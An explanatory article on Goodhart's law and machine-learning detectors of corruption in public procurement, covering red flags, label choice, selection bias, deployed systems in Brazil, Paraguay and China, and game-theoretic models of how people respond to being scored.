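# Goodhart's law and machine-learning detectors of misconduct in procurement, policing and audit

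## What Goodhart's law says about detectors of misconduct

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its link with what it measures once somebody uses it as a target or a basis for control. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who made the remark about monetary policy in 1975. Governments now train statistical models on old cases of corruption, bid rigging, tax evasion and crime, and use the results to decide whom to inspect, block or punish. Such a model can do well on the records used to build it and then do worse in service, because people react to it.

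Much of this happens in public procurement, the buying of goods, services and works by public bodies. Procurement accounts for about 13% of GDP in member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), according to the OECD's *Anti-Corruption and Integrity Outlook 2026* (2026), and it brings officials and firms into close contact over large sums. When the OECD surveyed 40 countries in 2024, 16 used data analytics to look for integrity risks in procurement and only three used AI. Some governments have since gone further. A model in the Chinese city of Hefei has scanned more than 200,000 bid files and supported police work on 324 cases of collusive bidding, according to *AI抓贪官，找陈年旧账里的破绽* (2026), a feature from the news site Phoenix (凤凰网). In October 2026, Russia's competition authority began using an AI system to look for cartels in state tenders, according to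 CNews' *В России ИИ начал искать картельные сговоры при госзакупках* (2026).

### One office and one score

For example, a manager in a city procurement office that signs a few hundred contracts a year might want a road-repair contract to go to a friend's firm. The manager could write specifications that only that firm can meet, leave the tender open for a week, and receive one bid.

An audit agency might use a classifier, a model trained on past cases that gives each new case a score or a yes/no verdict. Each past contract in the training data has a label, the recorded outcome that the classifier learns to predict, such as a conviction or an audit finding. These outcomes exist only for contracts that someone chose to inspect. The classifier uses the features of a road-repair contract to give it a score, say 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agency's threshold is 0.7, the contract is flagged.

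Several of those features are red flags, meaning measurable facts about a tender or contract that tend to accompany corruption. The best known is a tender with only one bidder. This can also have many innocent causes, including, according to the OECD, a small pool of suppliers, a badly designed tender, remote geography and poor outreach to firms. A flag therefore gives an inspector a reason to investigate but doesn't prove corruption. South Korea's system for detecting bid-rigging uses flags this way. It computes a score from the bid price, the number of participants and the procurement method, and a score above the threshold signals that officials should collect more information.

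*AI介入招投标预警腐败蛛丝马迹，核查定案还需人类顺藤摸瓜* (吕倩, 2026), an article for a Chinese business outlet, describes a case from Jiangshan, in China's Zhejiang province, that shows the difference between flagging misconduct and proving it. Years after 26 firms had bid for a city lighting project, software found only that the winner had unremarkable qualifications and evaluation marks well above the average. Investigators then had to establish that the firm's owner had lobbied the head of the tender through a local official and paid 500,000 yuan for the favour.

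A classifier's sensitivity is the share of real misconduct it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases it flags. Its precision is the share of flagged cases that are real misconduct, which determines how many wasted visits an inspector makes for each useful one. Lowering the threshold for flagging a contract catches more corrupt contracts but also flags more innocent ones. Precision also depends on how common corruption is, which the threshold does not affect.

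### Four uses of a score

The same number can serve very different purposes. In Hungary, for example, the share of tenders that draw only one bid is a red flag that has had more or less the whole range of uses.

The single-bid indicator is most harmless when people use it to study corruption and competition. An OECD review of Hungarian procurement put the single-bid rate at around 40% from 2019 to 2021 and 33% in 2022. No particular contract depends on such an estimate, so it gives a buyer little reason to care how many bids a tender attracts.

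That changes when an agency uses the indicator to choose whom to inspect. Hungary's procurement authority announced that every single-bid procedure would automatically trigger an investigation from the following year (Daily News Hungary, *Tenders with a single bidder to be declared invalid in Hungary soon*). An investigation under such a rule takes up some days of an honest buyer's time with paperwork, but it could end a corrupt buyer's career or lead to prison. The people with the most to hide therefore have the strongest motive to find out what triggers an inspection.

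A score can also trigger a block or penalty directly, without review by an inspector. The Hungarian authority said it would recommend declaring single-bid tenders invalid, and Wolf Theiss (2025), a law firm, noted that the country's competition authority gives similar advice for tenders with fewer than two bids. These are recommendations, so exceptions are still possible. Applied strictly, though, the rule would invalidate a tender from a hospital that needs a scanner from the only supplier in the region, as well as one from a mayor buying from a cousin. Honest buyers, who could have explained themselves to an inspector, would then need a second bid as much as dishonest ones do. The sums can be large even where people make the final decision. In Brazil, alerts from a government tool called ALICE led to the suspension or cancellation of tenders worth about €1.5 billion between 2019 and 2022,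 according to the OECD.

The stakes are highest when somebody judges an institution by its count of flags. Hungary committed to bring the share of single-bid procurement below 15% under the procedures that tied its EU money to reforms. From then on, the ministry, the buyers and the body that counts the bids all stood to gain from a lower figure. An official who notices that the second bid came from a firm with the winner's address therefore has little to gain by mentioning it.

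The trend in Hungary's single-bid share is hard to interpret. Wolf Theiss relays the competition authority's finding that the share fell between 2021 and 2023. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site summarising a *Financial Times* analysis of nearly 350,000 contracts, put the national share at a steady level of about 29%. Among firms linked to Viktor Orbán, who was prime minister throughout the period, the share of contracts won without a rival bid rose from 45% in 2010–23 to 69% in 2024–25. These counts probably cover different sets of contracts, but the national share can evidently stay flat or fall while the share rises among the contracts that first caused concern. The easiest way to meet the target would be to have a friendly firm submit a courtesy bid, and single-bid shares don't show whether this has happened.

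### Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. The British authorities adopted a new approach to monetary management in 1971, and Goodhart (1984) called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of the 1975 paper. Central banks in several countries were then choosing a monetary aggregate (a definition of the total stock of money) to guide policy, and each chose the one with the most stable relationship to national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. Oil shocks and inflation could explain some of this, but they could not so easily explain why the worst breakdowns seemed to occur in the aggregates that the banks had chosen as targets.

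Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog, he describes this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Some later evidence supports the remark. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, cites a comparison across developed economies in which the targeted aggregate behaved differently from the others in each country. Parker, Parsons and Azevedo record in *Goodhart's Law* that the snappier version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about examinations in 1997.

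Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on how to evaluate social programmes, reached a similar idea in the same decade, using examples from policing and schools. Under Campbell's law, as quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart's law does not cover this damage to the process itself. One of Campbell's examples was the clearance rate, the proportion of crimes that a police force solves. Officers under pressure to raise it can decline to record complaints they do not expect to solve, which makes the statistic less accurate. They can also undermine justice itself by offering a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to many unsolved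 burglaries, including some the burglar never committed.

The American economist Robert Lucas offered more of a mechanism than Goodhart or Campbell did. His *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) started from the standard way of modelling an economy, in which next period's state depends on the current state, policy, random shocks and a set of parameters θ. Economists estimated θ from past data and held it fixed while simulating what a different policy would do. But θ summarises how people decide what to buy, make and charge, and how they decide depends on the policy they expect, so θ changes when the policy changes. Lucas wrote this as θ(λ), where λ is the policy rule.

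One of Lucas's examples is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. Suppose firms produce more when prices are higher than they expected. As long as average inflation stays constant, higher inflation will reliably go with higher output in the data. But if a government then raises inflation permanently, it gains no output, because firms come to expect the higher rate. The relationship was real and gave good forecasts under the old policy, but it carried no information about what would happen under a new one.

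A classifier's test results are open to the same objection. Suppose an agency trains its model on contracts from 2015 to 2020, tests it on others from those years, and finds a sensitivity of 80%. That figure measures how well the model detects misconduct by people who did not know it would exist. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, model this problem formally, with training data free of manipulation and later subjects who alter their features at a cost.

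Lucas also concluded that people's responses to a rule are predictable only when they understand it, which is in tension with the usual instinct to keep a detector secret. If an agency changes its policy without any announced pattern, the public works out the new policy gradually and unevenly, and no one can forecast what people will do in the meantime.

These arguments don't establish how quickly or how much a given measure will become less reliable, so the effect has to be measured case by case. Goodhart wrote only that a regularity will "tend to" collapse, Lucas's argument assumes that people optimise, and a corrupt official in a small town may never learn which features the detector relies on.

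### Four ways for the link to break

Manheim and Garrabrant separate four mechanisms that are commonly called Goodhart's law. They warn that these categories do not match what Goodhart, Campbell or Lucas originally meant, and that several often operate at once. They distinguish a goal G from a measure M. In procurement, G is how corrupt a contract really is and M is the detector's score. The agency cannot observe G, so it acts on every contract where M is at or above some cutoff c.

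The mildest variant, regressional Goodhart, requires only an imperfect score. Suppose the score M is the true risk G plus noise. Contracts with very high scores will tend to have both high true risk and noise that raised their scores, such as a bidder falling ill or a deadline that straddled a holiday. If true risk and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, a contract that scores four points above average has an expected true risk only two points above average. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no choice of measure avoids this. *Embedded Agency (2019)*, a paper on the theory of decision-making agents, nonetheless calls it the easiest variant to correct for, because anyone who knows how noisy the score is can discount it.

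Discounting works less well when the noise has a long tail. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment (2024)* shows that the effect stays weak when errors are normally distributed, but that if they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, score and goal correlate negatively among the top scores. A procurement database could plausibly contain errors of the second kind. If clerks occasionally misplace a decimal point, the largest recorded cost overruns will be typing errors, and an inspector who starts at the top of the list may do worse than one who starts a little lower.

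Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those the model was trained on. Suppose that short tender deadlines are associated with favouritism in routine purchasing. After a flood, every buyer in the region purchases pumps and sandbags on two days' notice. Their scores rise sharply, but the old relationship no longer applies because the emergency explains the haste. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a change in regime. They distinguish it from a model being too simple to be accurate at the extremes. For example, a model might treat a supplier as steadily more suspicious as its share of a buyer's contracts rises to 100%, even though a water company may have that share because it is the only supplier.

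So far nobody has cheated, or even changed what they do. The agency has merely selected on a score.

In causal Goodhart, the authority's own intervention breaks the link between a measure and what it is meant to indicate. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a planner who uses a map of wind speeds to site windmills and builds so many that the wind drops. Hungary's single-bid rule may be another. A single bid is informative because tailored specifications and a reputation for favouritism keep rivals away. If the state voids every tender with one bid, every awarded contract will have at least two bidders, so this red flag can no longer distinguish one awarded contract from another, even if the tailoring continues. The OECD had a related worry that buyers might treat another Hungarian measure, compulsory market consultations before a tender, as a tick-the-box exercise.

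In adversarial Goodhart, the variant people usually think of first, someone whose goal differs from the agency's knows or guesses what it measures and acts on that knowledge. The manager in the city office, for example, asks the friend to find a second firm that will bid high and lose. 吕倩 expects this kind of adaptation in China, where bid riggers may well switch methods once a model can detect the old ones. Manheim and Garrabrant treat separately the case where the authority itself creates the motive. They name it after the cobras that people in colonial India supposedly bred to collect a bounty on dead ones. An audit agency would create such a motive if it paid its inspectors by the number of flags they confirmed.

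### A worked example

Suppose a country signs 100,000 public contracts in a year, of which 2,000 (2%) are corrupt and 98,000 are clean. The audit agency's classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, so it flags 1,600 of the corrupt contracts and 4,900 of the clean ones. Of the 6,500 flags, 1,600 are correct, a precision of about 25%, so about three in four visits to investigate flagged contracts find nothing. The classifier is quite good, but clean contracts outnumber corrupt ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false positives. If 20% of contracts were corrupt, the same classifier would have a precision of 80%.

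These accuracy figures are realistic. The OECD cites a study by Aldana, Falcón-Cortés and Larralde, who trained a model on 1.54 million Mexican contracts and correctly identified 88% of the corrupt ones and 94% of the rest. In the imaginary country, where 2% of contracts are corrupt, that model would raise 7,640 flags, and 23% of them would be correct.

Suppose half of the people behind the 1,600 corrupt contracts that the classifier caught work out why they were flagged. They arrange a losing bidder, lengthen the deadline, and otherwise carry on as before. The next year there are still 2,000 corrupt contracts, but the classifier flags only 800 of them. It still wrongly flags 4,900 honest contracts, because the people behind those have not changed their behaviour. Total flags fall to 5,700 and precision to 14%.

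The amount of corruption has not changed, but if the agency looks only at its flags, the obvious conclusion is that the classifier has deterred people. Flags are down by 12%. If the agency inspects every flagged contract and always reaches the right answer, confirmed cases have halved, from 1,600 to 800.

The drop in precision does not show that the classifier is being gamed. Precision would also drop if the same 800 contracts had become honest and the classifier flagged them at 5%, its rate for any clean contract.

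| | First year | 800 contracts hide their corruption | 800 contracts become honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt contracts | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| Flags | 6,500 | 5,700 | 5,740 |
| Correct flags | 1,600 | 800 | 800 |
| Precision | 25% | 14% | 14% |
| Corrupt contracts without a flag | 400 | 1,200 | 400 |
| Corrupt share of unflagged contracts | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.4% |

People can respond to a detector by gaming it, which changes what it picks up but not their conduct, or by improving their conduct. Both produce nearly the same figures where the agency is looking, but they leave different numbers of corrupt contracts among those nobody flagged. An agency that thoroughly inspected 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged contracts could expect to find about 13 corrupt ones if people were gaming the detector and about four if they had improved their conduct.

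### Where change can enter

A detector's results can change because of the people it targets, its data, or the people who use it. Buyers and suppliers can game the features it measures, stop their misconduct, or move their business to a procedure that draws less attention. Honest people also change their behavior. Wang Conghu, a professor at Renmin University who has studied Chinese procurement for more than 20 years, told 凤凰网 that since AI-assisted reviews of old projects began, some buyers hesitate even to hold normal meetings with firms.

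The data change because the results of each round of enforcement become training labels for the next. In the example, the agency confirms 800 cases in the second year, all involving people who failed to hide their misconduct. If it treats unflagged contracts as clean, the next training set will include the other 1,200 corrupt contracts as examples of good conduct, and the new model will learn from those wrong labels. Researchers call this cycle a feedback loop.

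Inspectors and their superiors also respond to a score. 吕倩 warns that investigators using the Chinese systems may prejudge a case if they treat an alert as a fact. An agency with a target faces subtler temptations, which Goodhart had already seen in central banks. *Goodhart's law* notes that authorities who have set a target want to show that they have met it, and may change their own behaviour, or go easy on manipulation they have noticed, to claim "a 'success'".

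## How a procurement risk model is built and what its labels measure

A procurement risk model uses administrative records to score contracts and list the ones to investigate. Its builders choose which records to use, what to measure in them, what counts as corruption and what score puts a contract on the list. These choices determine what the score measures and how easily people can change it.

### From tender records to a list of cases

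The process starts with the records in the procurement system, usually the call for tenders, the bids, the award notice and sometimes later amendments and payments. Many of the most useful facts are in other databases. An analyst must link the tender to a company register to learn whether two rival bidders have the same owner, and also needs the public payroll to learn whether a supplier's owner works for the buyer. The World Bank's *Governance Risk Assessment System (GRAS)* (2023) describes a tool, developed in Brazil, whose full framework has 60 red flags. Procurement records alone may be enough for about a third of them.

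The analyst then turns the records into features. If a buyer publishes a call on 3 March and closes it on 10 March, one feature is the seven days in between, and another might record whether seven days is below the legal minimum. Documents can become page counts or yes/no features, such as whether bidders have to visit the site. For some features, someone has to choose a cut-off, such as how large a cost overrun must be before it counts (the World Bank gives 5% as an example). Others describe a supplier's whole record, such as the share of its contracts it won as the only bidder.

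Court files are a good source of ideas for features. *Corruption red flags in public procurement* (Decarolis and Giorgiantonio, 2022) describes a case near Naples in which firms had to visit the worksite before bidding. The official they met there passed their names to the Casalesi, a clan of the Camorra mafia, who could then dissuade the firms from bidding. The paper therefore records whether other tenders required a site visit, and how much time firms had to make one.

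Each past contract also needs a label. An algorithm then looks for the combination of features that best predicts it. In the simplest version,

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

where each x is a feature and each b is a weight estimated from past cases. Ordinary least squares picks the weights that minimise the squared differences between scores and labels. With many features and few cases it also fits coincidences, so analysts often add a penalty for large weights. Ridge regression adds λΣb², which shrinks the weights towards zero, and LASSO adds λΣ|b|, which drops some features altogether. The analyst tunes λ, the strength of the penalty.

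A random forest grows many decision trees on random subsets of the data and combines their predictions. Each tree is a series of splits, such as "was the tender open for fewer than ten days?" Because each split depends on the ones before it, the model can learn that a short deadline matters only when the buyer also awards points for quality.

A flexible model can memorise its training cases, so builders need to test it on cases left out of training. In ten-fold cross-validation, they divide the data into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until every part has served as the test. Finally, they set a threshold above which the model flags a case. Decarolis and Giorgiantonio used a predicted value of about 0.19 for one of their models. An agency with staff for 200 inspections could instead inspect the 200 cases with the highest scores.

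### Italian roadworks

Decarolis and Giorgiantonio applied these methods to roadworks contracts that Italian counties and municipalities awarded between 2009 and 2015. Their larger dataset, from Italy's anti-corruption authority, covers 12,786 contracts in seven regions and includes 12 red flags. The smaller one covers 3,553 contracts whose tender documents they obtained from a private company. Reading those documents gave them 20 more flags, including many that the authority did not systematically track.

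Each contract's label was whether the police had ever investigated any owner or top manager of the winning firm for corruption, abuse of power or offences in public auctions. About 15% of contracts went to such firms, termed "corruption-risk firms" in the paper.

In the larger dataset, ordinary least squares found only one flag with a statistically significant link to the label, and only at the 10% level. The flag marks contracts awarded on a score that combines price with technical merit, instead of on price alone. LASSO and ridge regression also gave it the largest weight. In the smaller dataset, the link was stronger when the buyer gave more points for qualities that nobody can measure. That makes sense, since a buyer can use those points to favour a friend. Closing a tender sooner than the law allows also predicted a risky winner in that dataset. The random forest relied heavily on the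 number of words and pages in the call for tenders, although the usual way of ranking features favours those that take many different values.

The three linear models predicted poorly. In the larger dataset, their precision was about 23% and their sensitivity about 31%. It is hard to tell whether this beats guessing, because the share of contracts won by risky firms is 15% in the paper's summary statistics, but its error counts imply about 25%. At 25%, an inspector could do as well by picking contracts at random.

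The random forest looks far better, but its results don't show how it would do on new contracts. Its precision was 88% and its sensitivity 45% in the larger dataset, and 100% and 91% in the smaller one with all the flags included. Decarolis and Giorgiantonio attribute such results to the algorithm's tendency to fit its own training data very well.

This weakens one of the paper's main conclusions, that flags the authority does not track add a lot of predictive power. Adding them raised the random forest's F measure, which combines precision and sensitivity, from 0.88 to 0.95. But a flexible model usually fits its training data better when given more features, even meaningless ones. In the cross-validated LASSO and ridge regressions, the extra flags made practically no difference.

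The finding closest to Goodhart's law is that urgent contracts were slightly less likely, other things equal, to go to risky firms. Declaring a purchase urgent is an obvious red flag because it lets the buyer use a faster and less competitive procedure. Decarolis and Giorgiantonio argue that corrupt officials avoid the procedures they know the authority watches.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The urgency effect is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and only about 2% of the contracts invoked urgency. There are also no data from before the authority began monitoring. The number of days a tender stays open is offered as a second example, but its effect has a different sign in each of the two datasets.

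### What the labels record

The Italian study compares several possible labels for the same contracts, which is unusual. Convictions are the most reliable evidence, but they are rare. Decarolis and Giorgiantonio went through 20 years of corruption sentences from Italy's highest court and could link only 2% of the contracts in their larger dataset to convicted firms. A model trained on convictions learns to predict what the courts proved, which depends on how well the courts work.

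Police investigations are much more common, but they don't prove guilt. Typically another firm had made an allegation, and the police spent a couple of weeks checking whether it was reasonable before opening a case. A firm whose rivals are afraid of it, or are involved in the scheme, might therefore never receive the label. The label also applies to the whole firm, so if the police once investigated a manager over a school contract in another town, all of the firm's road resurfacing contracts count as risky.

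Labels based on sanctions cover a narrower range of misconduct. In Italy, the police can have a firm debarred from public contracts without a conviction if they see a serious risk of criminal infiltration, especially by the mafia. Only about 1% of contracts went to firms that had ever been debarred this way. These labels would miss an official who takes bribes from an otherwise respectable builder.

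Cost overruns and delays can be used as labels without relying on police or judges, but the Italian data on them covered fewer than half of the contracts. They also had almost no correlation with investigations (0.001 for overruns and −0.013 for delays), since a road can be late because of rain as well as bribery. Even convictions and investigations had a correlation of only 0.11, partly because convictions are so rare. Two agencies could therefore build "corruption risk" models from the same tenders, choose different labels, and end up inspecting quite different firms.

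Press reports are easier to obtain than any of these. Sanchez-Graells, in *Unpacking the logic behind the magic in the use of AI*, criticises a 2022 working paper by Pastor Sanz that used press reports to assess Spanish public contracts from 2020 and 2021. Pastor Sanz read the country's ten leading newspapers for suspected irregularities involving a buyer and a company, then marked every public contract awarded to that company as "doubtful". This produced 765 doubtful contracts, 0.36% of the total. They went to 25 companies, one of which received 508.

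Sanchez-Graells objects that this treats a company as either wholly corrupt or wholly clean, although a firm may bribe for one contract and compete honestly for the next. It also treats buyers as passive, so a public body involved in a scandal attracts no suspicion over its dealings with other firms. It counts separate offices and branches as a single institution. Sanchez-Graells argues that, at best, the method finds contracts likely to attract allegations and press coverage. A simpler problem with the data is that a model could find two-thirds of the doubtful contracts just by learning to recognise one company.

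Audit findings come from examining the accounts, but they still involve judgement. Ash, Galletta and Giommoni (2021), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anti-Corruption Policy*, used audits of Brazilian municipalities that two earlier research teams had converted into data. One team coded 42% of the observations as corrupt and the other 24%, although the two covered largely the same audits. Under a broader definition that included possible mismanagement, the first team's figure rose to 76% of audited municipalities.

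| Label | How common it was | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction | 1–2% of Italian roadworks contracts | Corruption that courts never prove |
| Police investigation | 15% of Italian roadworks contracts | Corruption that nobody reports, and which of a firm's contracts were corrupt |
| Debarment | About 1% of Italian roadworks contracts | Bribery by firms with no apparent criminal ties |
| Press report | 0.36% of Spanish contracts | Corruption that no newspaper covers |
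| Audit finding | 24% or 42% in Brazilian municipal data | Corruption outside the audited items, or that leaves no trace in the files |

### Selective labels and the Brazilian lottery

A label may also be missing because nobody inspected the contract, a problem known as selective labels. Suppose a country has 2,000 contracts with a single bidder and 8,000 with several, and 10% of each group are corrupt. Auditors distrust single bids, so they inspect half of those contracts and only 5% of the others. They find 100 corrupt contracts with a single bidder and 40 with several.

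If the analyst treats every contract without an audit finding as clean, the apparent corruption rate is 5% for single-bid contracts (100 of 2,000) and 0.5% for the others (40 of 8,000). A model trained on these labels will rate single-bid contracts as ten times as likely to be corrupt, although a single bid makes no difference. The gap arises because the auditors suspected single-bid contracts and audited them more often.

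The analyst can do better by training only on the inspected contracts, which gives the correct rate of 10% in both groups. But this works only if the auditors chose contracts more or less at random within each group. If they followed tips, or went where they knew somebody, the inspected contracts would differ from the rest in ways the database does not record, and no algorithm could fully correct for that.

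Brazil had an unusually good solution. In 2003 its government began choosing municipalities for audit by lottery, mainly to make the choice fair. About four times a year it drew 50 to 60 of them, with a separate draw for each state. Cities of more than 500,000 people were excluded. A team of 10 to 15 federal auditors then spent around two weeks in each municipality checking a random selection of the federal money it had received. Because reputations, tips and politics did not affect the draw, the municipalities selected in a state should resemble the eligible ones that were not.

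Ash and colleagues trained a classifier on the results, using 797 items from the municipalities' annual budgets as features. Their main label was whether auditors had found severe irregularities such as illegal procurement, fraud, favouritism or over-invoicing. Their algorithm, gradient boosting, builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.

On data held back from training, the classifier was right 72% of the time. Calling every municipality clean would have been right 58% of the time, and a penalised logistic regression did no better. Given one corrupt and one clean municipality, the classifier ranked the corrupt one higher about 78% of the time. That figure rose to 90% with the other team's coding of the audits, so the choice of label substantially affected measured performance.

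The authors then simulated an agency that used the scores to choose its audits. Under the lottery, about 203 audits a year uncovered 95 corrupt municipalities. Auditing the 203 municipalities with the highest scores would have uncovered about 80% more. Alternatively, the agency could have found 95 with 111 audits. The published version, *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy* (Ash, Galletta and Giommoni, 2025), likewise reports almost twice as many detections for the same number of audits.

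These are much better grounds for trusting a score than the Italian study offers, because the labels come from audits assigned by lottery and the classifier was tested on unseen data. But the classifier scores a whole municipality's finances, so it can help auditors choose which town to visit but not which contract to examine. The simulation also uses budgets that officials drew up before any such classifier could select them for audit. Ash and colleagues call the gains a likely upper bound on long-term deterrence. Savvier mayors might learn to evade the classifier, and those who discover that they have low scores might steal more.

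Another of their results shows how hard this would be to notice. After an audit that found corruption, a municipality's predicted corruption fell by roughly 18 percentage points on average. The authors take this as a sign that audits work and that the score tracks real conduct, and they checked that cuts in total spending did not explain the drop. But the outcome they measured is the score itself, which could fall because a mayor stopped stealing or because the mayor learned to move the money through less conspicuous budget lines.

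Since 2016, Brazil has chosen some municipalities for audit with a risk score built from earlier audits. This may catch more corruption, but these municipalities are not drawn by lottery, so the labels from their audits are again subject to selection bias.

### Which flags are cheap to change

A red flag is most useful if it still works after people find out about it, which depends on what it costs to remove. Decarolis and Giorgiantonio give the example of a corrupt buyer who can choose between a scored tender, which is easier to steer, and one decided on price alone. Suppose the two are worth Vₛ and Vₚ to the buyer, the chances of getting caught are pₛ and pₚ, and getting caught costs F. The buyer gives up the scored tender only if

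(pₛ − pₚ)F > Vₛ − Vₚ

Suppose the bribe is €50,000 and scoring raises the friend's chance of winning from 30% to 90%. Scoring is then worth an extra €30,000 in expected bribes. If getting caught would cost the buyer €600,000, switching away from scoring pays only when scoring adds more than five percentage points to the risk of getting caught. Below that, the buyer will keep using scored tenders even though everyone knows they are a red flag.

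Flags that describe paperwork usually fail this test because the right-hand side is close to zero. An official can extend a deadline from seven days to twenty, drop the word "urgent" or pad the call for tenders to a normal length, and lose almost nothing. If the specifications still fit only one firm, a longer deadline doesn't give the others a chance of winning.

Price is different because a firm normally has to charge less to clear a flag for overcharging, and the overcharge pays for the bribe. Charging less is therefore close to an improvement in conduct. The firm can still evade the flag by selling something so unusual that it has no reference price, or by bidding low and recovering the money through later amendments.

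Ownership is moderately hard to disguise. A businessman can put a company in somebody else's name, but then has to pay that person and trust them not to talk or keep the profits. Other databases may also show that the stand-in is an unlikely owner. According to the World Bank, GRAS flagged 450 companies whose registered shareholders were receiving welfare payments or working in low-skilled jobs, a check that a wealthier stand-in would be more likely to pass.

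The Italian study did not test the argument about costs behind this ranking. Some indirect evidence supports the idea that people don't bother to hide things until somebody looks. GRAS found 857 companies that had won bids against firms with which they shared a shareholder, and the World Bank remarks that such links are not necessarily well hidden. If people do wait until somebody looks, a new detector will probably find the most when it is first used.

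### Systems in use

Several governments have used such tools, though not all of the tools rely on a trained classifier. GRAS began as a pilot in late 2022 in the Brazilian states of Mato Grosso and Rio de Janeiro and the cities of São Paulo and Porto Alegre. It links more than 2 million contracts to data on companies, public employees, election campaigns, welfare payments and sanctions. Auditors and prosecutors select the red flags that interest them and get a list of matching firms. GRAS needs no labels because these users, not an algorithm trained on past cases, decide which combinations look suspicious. But the World Bank warns that poorly trained users can quickly reach attractive but wrong conclusions.

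One case started with a tip about a company in the state of Rio de Janeiro that had won 11 contracts worth more than 16 million reais (US$3.2 million). It was registered as a caterer, but also to repair ships, rent out cars and sell petrochemicals. One shareholder was on a welfare programme for poor families and had supplied a local politician's campaign. The other worked at a federal hospital, and most of the company's contracts were for hospital food. These facts don't prove fraud, but they give an investigator good reason to look further.

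Most of the pilot's reported results are counts of flags. They include flags on about 800 firms that won contracts while under sanctions and 500 owned by public servants who worked for the buying agency. The World Bank also credits GRAS with contributing to two federal police investigations in one state. Some of the flagged facts are breaches in themselves, but the counts don't measure how many of the firms had done anything corrupt, or how many corrupt firms the system missed.

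Paraguay's tool can be used before a contract is signed. *From Fishing to Catching* (De Michele and Cruz Vieyra, 2022) describes seven flags that the national procurement agency developed with the Inter-American Development Bank and Microsoft. Four cover contract values kept just below the thresholds for stricter procedures, for example by splitting one purchase in two. The other three cover suppliers under sanctions, payments made before a contract was signed, and payments that total more than the contract is worth.

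In a hypothetical example, a public body opens a tender for 175 million guaraníes of fuel. The system finds that the same body has already signed a fuel contract for 101 million that year. The total of 276 million requires competitive bidding, so an official at the agency, called a verifier, can hold the tender back. Less serious flags lead only to a comment, or to a formal declaration by the buyer that there is no fraud.

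Several of these flags describe something the rules forbid, so they need no label, and the obvious way to avoid them is to obey the rule. But the system identifies similar purchases by their catalogue code, so a buyer might be able to split an order without being flagged by filing half of it under another code. De Michele and Cruz Vieyra also cite studies from Italy, Latvia and the Czech Republic in which buyers adjusted contract values to stay below the thresholds.

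Their account covers the pilot's design but not its effect on corruption. Three years later, in November 2025, Paraguay was still developing the approach. Its finance ministry was selecting a consultant to write a manual on red flags in health procurement (MEF, 2025), and its procurement agency was assessing bids for further AI work (DNCP, *INFORME DE COMITE DE EVALUACION N°4712025*, 2025).

The Chinese systems compare documents across many tenders to find specifications that fit one company too closely, bids with suspiciously similar text, and evaluators who keep giving the same firm high marks. Some of these checks look for collusion between bidders. 吕倩 reports that after software picked out an old lighting contract in Jiangshan, a city in Zhejiang, the local anti-corruption body checked other projects involving the same people and found more problems. A platform in Shanghai has reviewed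 12,000 past construction projects since its trial began on 28 May 2026. In September the province of Anhui, which includes Hefei, ordered a review by both people and AI of every construction project since 2021.

Running the software on old projects largely avoids Goodhart's law, because the bidders wrote their documents before they knew about the software and can't rewrite them now. Good results on those projects are therefore weak evidence of how well the same software will work on next year's tenders. Hefei's collusion cases don't settle that question either, because the published figures leave out how many honest bids the model flagged and whether bidders have since changed their methods. In all these places, people still make the final decision.

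None of the results reported for GRAS, Paraguay or the Chinese systems is an evaluation of performance since launch. For that, an agency would have to measure precision and sensitivity on new contracts, including a sample the system had not flagged, and repeat the measurements as people got used to the system. The Italian and Brazilian studies measured accuracy only on past data.

In November 2026 the General Services Administration, which handles much of the US federal government's purchasing, asked companies what they could offer to detect contracting fraud (Will, 2026, *GSA seeks tech to combat government contracting fraud*). Replies are due by 10 December, and the agency plans a day of vendor demonstrations before a possible tender. The agency had recently announced $13 billion in suspected procurement fraud, and an official said that "human judgment and privacy protections guide every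 decision".

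## Models of how people respond to a classifier that judges them

Researchers have built mathematical models in which an agency picks a classifier and the people being judged decide whether removing a red flag is worth the trouble. The models show what the amount of gaming depends on, but they don't predict how much a real detector will face.

### A game between an agency and the people it scores

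*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts with an example from school admissions. The number of books in a household is a good predictor of a child's success at school, so an admissions office might want to use it. But books are cheap, and parents who know that the office counts them can buy many that nobody reads.

The model that gave the field its name is a game with two moves. The agency first publishes a classifier f, which gives each case +1 (a pass) or −1 (a flag). A person with features x then chooses which features y to present. Changing from x to y costs c(x, y), and the person picks the y that maximises

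f(y) − c(x, y)

A pass is worth +1 to a person and a flag is worth −1, so passing is worth 2 more than being flagged. Someone who would pass anyway changes nothing. Someone who would be flagged makes whichever change earns a pass and reduces their payoff least, as long as the reduction is less than 2. The agency wants to classify as many people as possible correctly according to their original features.

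Suppose the only feature is the number of days a tender stays open. In the old records, tenders open for at least 21 days were honest and shorter ones were rigged. Each extra day costs the buyer 0.25. If the agency passes every tender open for at least 21 days, a buyer who had planned 14 days will add seven, at a cost of 1.75, to get a pass. All the rigged tenders planned for 14 to 20 days now pass, and the agency catches only those planned for 13 days or fewer.

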